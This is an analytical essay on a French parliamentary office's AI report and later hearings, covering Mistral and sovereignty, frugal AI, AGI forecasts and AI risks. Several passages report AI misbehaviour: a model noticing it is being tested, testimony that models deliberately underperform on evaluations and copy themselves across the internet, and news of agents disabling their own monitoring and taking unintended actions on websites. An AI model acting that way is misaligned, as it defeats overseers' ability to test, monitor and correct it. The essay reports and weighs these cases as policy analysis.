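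Concern about a takeover extends beyond his party. In *Préserver Mistral AI*, a written question to the economy minister, the radical-left deputy Sophia Chikirou warns of reports that Apple was considering buying the company. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (January 2025) described Mistral as the only European start-up left that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google. When Mistral later appeared before an inquiry committee on digital dependence, the chair noted that all its main competitors were from outside Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42*.

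Mistral has stayed independent so far, but partly by working with foreign partners. It built its "sovereign" computing service, Mistral Compute, with Nvidia, according to ActuIA's *Mistral AI and Nvidia towards a sovereign AI infrastructure in Europe*. French Tech Journal's *Europe’s AI sovereignty push gets complicated* describes a deal in which Mistral helps Microsoft expand its European computing capacity and Microsoft offers Mistral's models in its own products. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* announces a collaboration worth hundreds of millions of euros with a Saudi firm, and says Mistral may use that firm's data centres.

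None of this is a foreign takeover, and the income may help Mistral avoid one. But Sabatou focuses on shareholders and misses other sources of dependence, such as suppliers, sales channels and data centres.

### Is frugal AI a strategy or an excuse?

If France can't match American spending, it could try frugal AI, which is designed to do a task with less computing power, data and energy. The rapporteurs favoured it in 2024, mainly for environmental reasons, but Sabatou also said at the time that France had to invest more in supercomputers. At the Office's hearing of 2 April 2026, he asked a panel of researchers whether frugality was also an excuse for the gap between European and American investment.

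They all defended it, according to OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026), though for different reasons. Patrick Pérez, who runs the Paris laboratory Kyutai, said that robots, vehicles and devices for disabled people need small models that work without a connection to a data centre. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, of Inria, cited energy limits and the value of existing scientific knowledge. He had earlier described how an Inria robotics team's work could move some calculations from graphics chips to ordinary processors, at a hundredth of the cost. Raja Chatila noted that the brain reasons on a few dozen watts.

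Laurent Simon, a computer scientist at Bordeaux, cautioned that a model that converses in ordinary language first has to learn from as much text as possible, and that this stage "cannot be frugal". Developers can then use distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller one, to keep only the knowledge that a particular job requires. So a small French model may still depend on a large one that somebody else paid to train. Pérez also admitted that the large general models were not becoming more frugal.

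By 30 April Sabatou was defending frugal AI as "a very good solution" in its own right. He wanted public contracts to include clauses that reward low pollution and energy use, which would favour French products over American ones. He also suggested building small data centres in towns, where their waste heat could warm homes. When he presented the conclusions that morning, he acknowledged that performance was hard to separate from model size and computing power, and that the best models were American or possibly Chinese.

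His most concrete proposal is the procurement idea, which would give French suppliers a public customer, as the TGV's makers had. But an energy clause would help them only if their products use less energy, and American companies sell small models too. Officials would also need reliable measurements. Pérez and Gerbeau had explained four weeks earlier that even one model's footprint is hard to measure, because most published figures leave out the failed experiments and earlier models behind it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made a more direct request when he told French deputies that public procurement must serve European companies, as Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch* reports.

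Szczepanski (2026), in *Mistral AI*, argues that Mistral has made a selling point of having less power than the leaders by offering customers local installation and control over their data. This is close to Sabatou's hope that France can compete on something other than size. But Mistral, France's leading AI company, evidently doesn't think frugality is enough. It is also building its large data centre near Paris, and its announcement of the Saudi deal includes plans for frontier models, the most capable kind, which generally take a great deal of computing power to train.

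Campus IA, a data centre planned east of Paris, is harder to reconcile with either frugality or sovereignty. Arnaud Saint-Martin, the local deputy, raised it at the April meeting. He said it would be the largest in Europe, a partnership with Nvidia and Mistral. He also said Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds would put in €35 billion, although he later said that the Abu Dhabi fund MGX was financing only part of the site. By his account, it will cover 70 hectares of farmland and use as much electricity as the Flamanville nuclear plant produces. Saint-Martin opposes the project, and nobody at the meeting checked his figures.

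Sabatou agreed with him about the gigantism and put forward his idea of small urban data centres. Piednoir asked whether Campus IA would at least reuse its heat, and Saint-Martin said it could not, for security reasons. OPECST's minutes of the exchange contain no answer from Sabatou on the foreign money, although he had worried in 2024 about much smaller foreign stakes in Mistral.

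## How seriously does the report take the dangers of AI?

Besides dependence on foreign technology, the rapporteurs discuss six main dangers. The longest discussion concerns the one they think least likely.

| Danger | Pages, roughly | The rapporteurs' view |
|---|---|---|
| AGI and existential risk | 11 | Less likely than AGI itself, which is uncertain |
| Cultural and cognitive uniformity | 10 | A grave risk, with lasting effects on small children |
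| Jobs | 6 | Tasks will change more than jobs will disappear |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | AI makes large attacks easier |
| Energy use | 2 | Growing, and a threat to climate targets |
| Disinformation and deepfakes | 2 | An old problem on a new scale |

None of the report's 18 recommendations is specifically about disinformation, cyberattacks, energy use or a loss of control over AI. Schooling, training at work, talks with unions and French-language data each have their own recommendation.

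The evidence on the more immediate dangers is uneven. On disinformation, Sabatou and colleagues cite a study of 136,000 fact-checks in which AI-made fakes became much more common from spring 2023. The study doesn't show that the fakes changed anyone's vote. On cyberattacks, they rely heavily on a guide in which Anssi, the French cybersecurity agency, advises developers to secure their training data and limit the use of AI for writing critical code.

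The rapporteurs' fear that AI will make everyone think alike is more speculative. Narassiguin told OPECST that a goldfish can pay attention for eight seconds and the generation that grew up with screens for nine. No solid research supports this popular comparison. She also called AI's environmental impact considerable, while Chaize said at the same meeting that no serious studies of it existed yet, according to the minutes.

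### The case that AGI is uncertain

The rapporteurs consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any cognitive task a person can, possible but "not at all certain". They consider the "singularity", the point at which such a system overtakes people, less likely, and "existential risk", a threat to humanity's survival, less likely still.

If each step depends on the one before, that order must be right, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. Suppose, only for illustration, that AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, that it then has a 50 per cent chance of overtaking people, and that this has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The overall risk is:

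0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.025

That is 2.5 per cent, which most people would find far too high for a risk to everyone alive. The rapporteurs give no figures of their own. A disaster also might not need every step, since an AI system could be dangerous at hacking or biology even if it were still worse than people at many other things.

Much of their case concerns scaling laws, the measured regularities by which models improve as computing power, data and size grow. They cite *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

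prediction error ≈ E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The error measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and E is the part that more training can't remove. Both exponents are about 0.3, so each tenfold increase in parameters roughly halves the second term.

The rapporteurs object that scaling laws are conjectures rather than laws, and that progress could plateau. Their caution about the future is fair, because the laws don't show which abilities appear at a given level of error, or whether developers will find enough data and chips. But their view of AGI isn't quite consistent. On one page they write that no rational analysis justifies predicting AGI in the short or medium term, and on the next that scaling laws make it "fairly probable". In the summary, Sabatou and his colleagues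 keep only the doubt and call the laws "fragile". Narassiguin went further when she told the Office that AGI was "uncertain and distant".

The rapporteurs also collected evidence on both sides. Siméon Campos of SaferAI showed them a projection of growing computing power up to 2032 that accounted for infrastructure limits. GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam, and a DeepMind model had solved an open mathematical problem whose answer wasn't in its training data. By contrast, the computer scientist Gérard Berry compared AGI to the perfect storage of electricity, a recurring hope that keeps failing in practice.

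The rapporteurs' most recent evidence was an article in The Information, a technology news site, published less than three weeks before the vote. In it, unnamed OpenAI employees said the company's next model was improving much less than earlier ones had. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, replied that progress had not hit a wall. Neither anonymous employees nor a chief executive with a product to sell is a very good source, so the rapporteurs were right to leave the question open.

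### Musk on one side, LeCun on the other

The report's summary uses Elon Musk and Yann LeCun to represent the whole debate. Musk fears that AGI threatens humanity and wants people to merge with machines so that they can compete. LeCun thinks current AI is very far from AGI because it lacks common sense and real autonomy. Narassiguin cited the same two men when she presented the report.

Musk is a poor guide to the views of the researchers who were worried. He is an entrepreneur who owned both an AI company and a maker of brain implants, so he had money at stake. In the full report, Sabatou and colleagues also describe a middle group, the "moderate pessimists", who don't know whether AGI will arrive but think its consequences would be so large that governments should prepare. Their main example is Yoshua Bengio, whom they describe as the most cited AI researcher in the world and who told them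 he was "agnostic" about AGI. They consider his position more scientific than that of Musk's camp, yet they give it less than a page and leave it out of the summary. They also leave out Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023 to warn about AI and won the Nobel Prize in physics in October 2024.

The report spends about five pages on the "techno-pessimists", Musk's camp. Much of this is a history of transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology, covering Dante, cryonics and uploading minds to computers. The rapporteurs argue that techno-pessimism is sometimes a front for this movement, a way to frighten people about AI and then offer them implants. That fits Musk, and it partly fits Laurent Alexandre, who told the rapporteurs that people would most likely respond to AGI by enhancing their own brains.

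But the only other witness the rapporteurs place in this camp is Campos, who said AI would probably be the cause of his death, and they report nothing he said in favour of transhumanism. By their own account, Bengio signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so supporting a pause can't be a reliable sign of transhumanist aims. Even if Musk's motives are bad, the rapporteurs need to answer the arguments of Bengio, or Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

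A response to the dangers of AI would have to address alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. The summary mentions alignment briefly as a stage in fine-tuning a model, and later as an ethical question about how to make AI respect human values and rights. Sabatou and colleagues list good practices, regulation, technological sovereignty and education as remedies. These may help, but they don't include research on how to check what goals a model is actually pursuing.

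The rapporteurs describe a 2024 test in which Anthropic's Claude 3 remarked, without prompting, that it seemed to be in a test. They treat this as a sign of growing ability, but it also makes testing less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

### An approach "exclusively" about risk

The rapporteurs reject an approach turned "exclusively" towards risks in their first recommendation. They trace this approach to the British summit of 2023. In the summary, they don't explain which parts of the earlier safety work should continue, although Bengio's international report on AI safety came out of the same series of summits.

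Daniel Salmon spoke about mental health, energy use and the loss of human diversity to uniform thinking. He disliked hearing all this presented as inevitable, and pointed out that governments had managed to set limits on genetics. When he later objected that it could look as if the risks were being hidden, Piednoir replied that the report covered both the benefits and the risks.

The word "exclusively" supports Piednoir, since it leaves room for work on risk. But Salmon was worried about how people would read the recommendation. Apart from the trustworthy-AI programme Confiance.ai, little in the other 17 recommendations would reassure someone who shares that worry.

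Piednoir had earlier asked whether a moratorium on AI, an idea he associated with Musk, made sense when children were already using the technology. Narassiguin called it "totally illusory", because any company on the planet could invest in AI. She added that Musk was asking for a moratorium while spending heavily to overtake his competitors.

Her practical argument is weaker for the most advanced models than for AI in general, since few companies can buy tens of thousands of chips. The 2023 letter also called only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which is much less than a ban on AI. Still, a pause would have needed American and Chinese rivals to agree, and she had good reason to doubt that they would.

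The deputy Joël Bruneau then asked whether AI was still a tool if it could command itself. Narassiguin and Sabatou both said it was, for now. Narassiguin thought other risks were more urgent than existential ones, but she wanted a human to stay in the loop and accepted that someone might one day invent a conscious AI. Sabatou gave the example of voice recognition on a phone, which doesn't really address Bruneau's question about control.

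On AGI, Sabatou reported LeCun's view that generative AI was reaching a glass ceiling, and said that adding more data no longer had the same effect. He thought progress might slow, though better architectures and algorithms might prevent this. The minutes contain no statement from him on existential risk or the moratorium.

### The hearing of 2 April 2026

At the Office's public hearing on AI in April 2026, Sabatou contrasted LeCun's view with Bengio's, a better choice than Musk's. He told a panel of researchers that most tests showed exponential progress, and asked whether it would reach a ceiling. He recalled that LeCun had compared research to digging until one hits a layer of granite, while Bengio had thought AGI could arrive very soon. This makes Bengio sound more confident than the 2024 report did when it described him as "agnostic", though he could be unsure about AGI and still think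 it might come soon.

According to OPECST's minutes, none of the researchers predicted a ceiling or gave a date for AGI. Patrick Pérez said that language models had gone from primary-school to university level in some fields in a year. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau said they had gone from student to researcher level in mathematics, and that some colleagues at Inria could now finish proofs in hours that would have taken them weeks. He also warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, raised questions about loss of control.

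Jean Ponce, a computer vision researcher who has worked with LeCun, thought further progress would need new inventions. One candidate is LeCun's "world models", which learn how their surroundings behave. The philosopher Daniel Andler took up the comparison to granite and said researchers had never broken through some of its layers.

The most detailed warnings came in the second session, from Arthur Grimonpont, head of advocacy at CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety. He described four risks: manipulation of information, help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the behaviour of the models themselves. He said that, according to experts, current AI had already made an artificial pandemic five times more likely. The figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and he didn't name the study it came from.

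He had more direct evidence about behaviour. He said that advanced models can recognise a test and deliberately do badly if a high score might stop their developers from releasing them, and that they can copy themselves across the internet. Researchers had begun to observe such behaviour, at least in experiments, which show what a model can do under certain conditions but not how often it would do it elsewhere.

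Grimonpont made three requests:

1. Protect the existing laws and apply them strictly, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.
2. Make large public investments in AI conditional on the development of safe and reliable systems.
3. Negotiate a binding international agreement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, to ban uses and abilities of AI that pose unacceptable risks across borders.

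To support the first, he noted that the EU had imposed only one fine under the Digital Services Act, of €120 million on X, which he put at 0.02 per cent of its owner's fortune. The treaty would be much harder to achieve, because a model's abilities are difficult to test and its files are easy to copy, whereas nuclear inspectors can measure uranium.

Narassiguin concluded that existential risks remained very present and had been "a little" neglected in favour of shorter-term ones, which she herself had argued for prioritising in 2024. She then moved on to sovereignty.

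At the end, Piednoir said he was convinced that nobody could stop AI. He recalled a video CeSIA had helped to make about a paperclip factory, based on a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips ends up turning everything into them. Raja Chatila said the video showed what a stupid AI could produce, and Piednoir agreed that it was a caricature. But in the thought experiment, the machine is highly capable and does harm because people gave it the wrong goal.

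None of the seven recommendations the Office adopted four weeks later deals specifically with loss of control. The last, on respect for French and European rules, resembles Grimonpont's first request, and the AI Act's duties on the most powerful models cover some of his concerns. The Office did not take up his other two requests.

Narassiguin spoke that day of the risks of data leaks, employees' hidden use of AI, disinformation and cyberattacks. OPECST's minutes don't show which parts of the 2024 report she had in mind when she called it partly obsolete. When Arnaud Saint-Martin raised autonomous weapons, she suggested that the Office study them. She cited Anthropic's decision to stop working with the American defence department over unethical use of its tools, and said it would be a problem to depend on companies' ethics in such matters.

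### Did progress slow down?

The slowdown that Sabatou thought possible in 2024 did not happen. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, it reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was above that trend. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

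Sabatou had allowed for this, saying that better methods might keep progress going. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, were one such method. OpenAI had released an early one in September 2024, two months before the Office voted. LeCun may still be right that AGI needs a different architecture, because high scores on these tests don't settle the question.

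Another of Sabatou's claims has held up less well. On 30 April 2026, while presenting the joint conclusions, he called "reasoning model" a misleading name for what was only an illusion of mathematical reasoning, though he accepted that the method gave much more robust results. Chatila and Laurent Simon had made similar remarks at the hearing. The 2024 summary also states that AI without logic is only an illusion of intelligence.

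At the same hearing, Piednoir wondered whether AI might help to prove very old conjectures. By the end of the year, AI had settled several famous problems. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof of how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. In early December, Anthropic published a counterexample by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that a formal version had passed computer proof checkers.

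A proof checker accepts an argument only if every step follows from the rules, so the mathematics in these proofs is not an illusion. At the hearing, Simon made the narrower point that false reasoning can still lead to a correct conclusion, and he compared the text a model writes on the way to an answer to a novel in which a character thinks aloud. His point can still hold for answers nobody has checked, and a valid proof doesn't reveal how the model found it. He proposed letting the model explore and then using formal methods to filter out what is wrong. The rapporteurs had recommended research on combining the two kinds of AI in 2024, and that advice has held up much better than the remark about an illusion.

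In October 2026, ABC News described OpenAI agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety controls (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*), and Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). Anthropic called the impact minimal, but such cases make voice recognition look like an even weaker answer to Bruneau's question about control.
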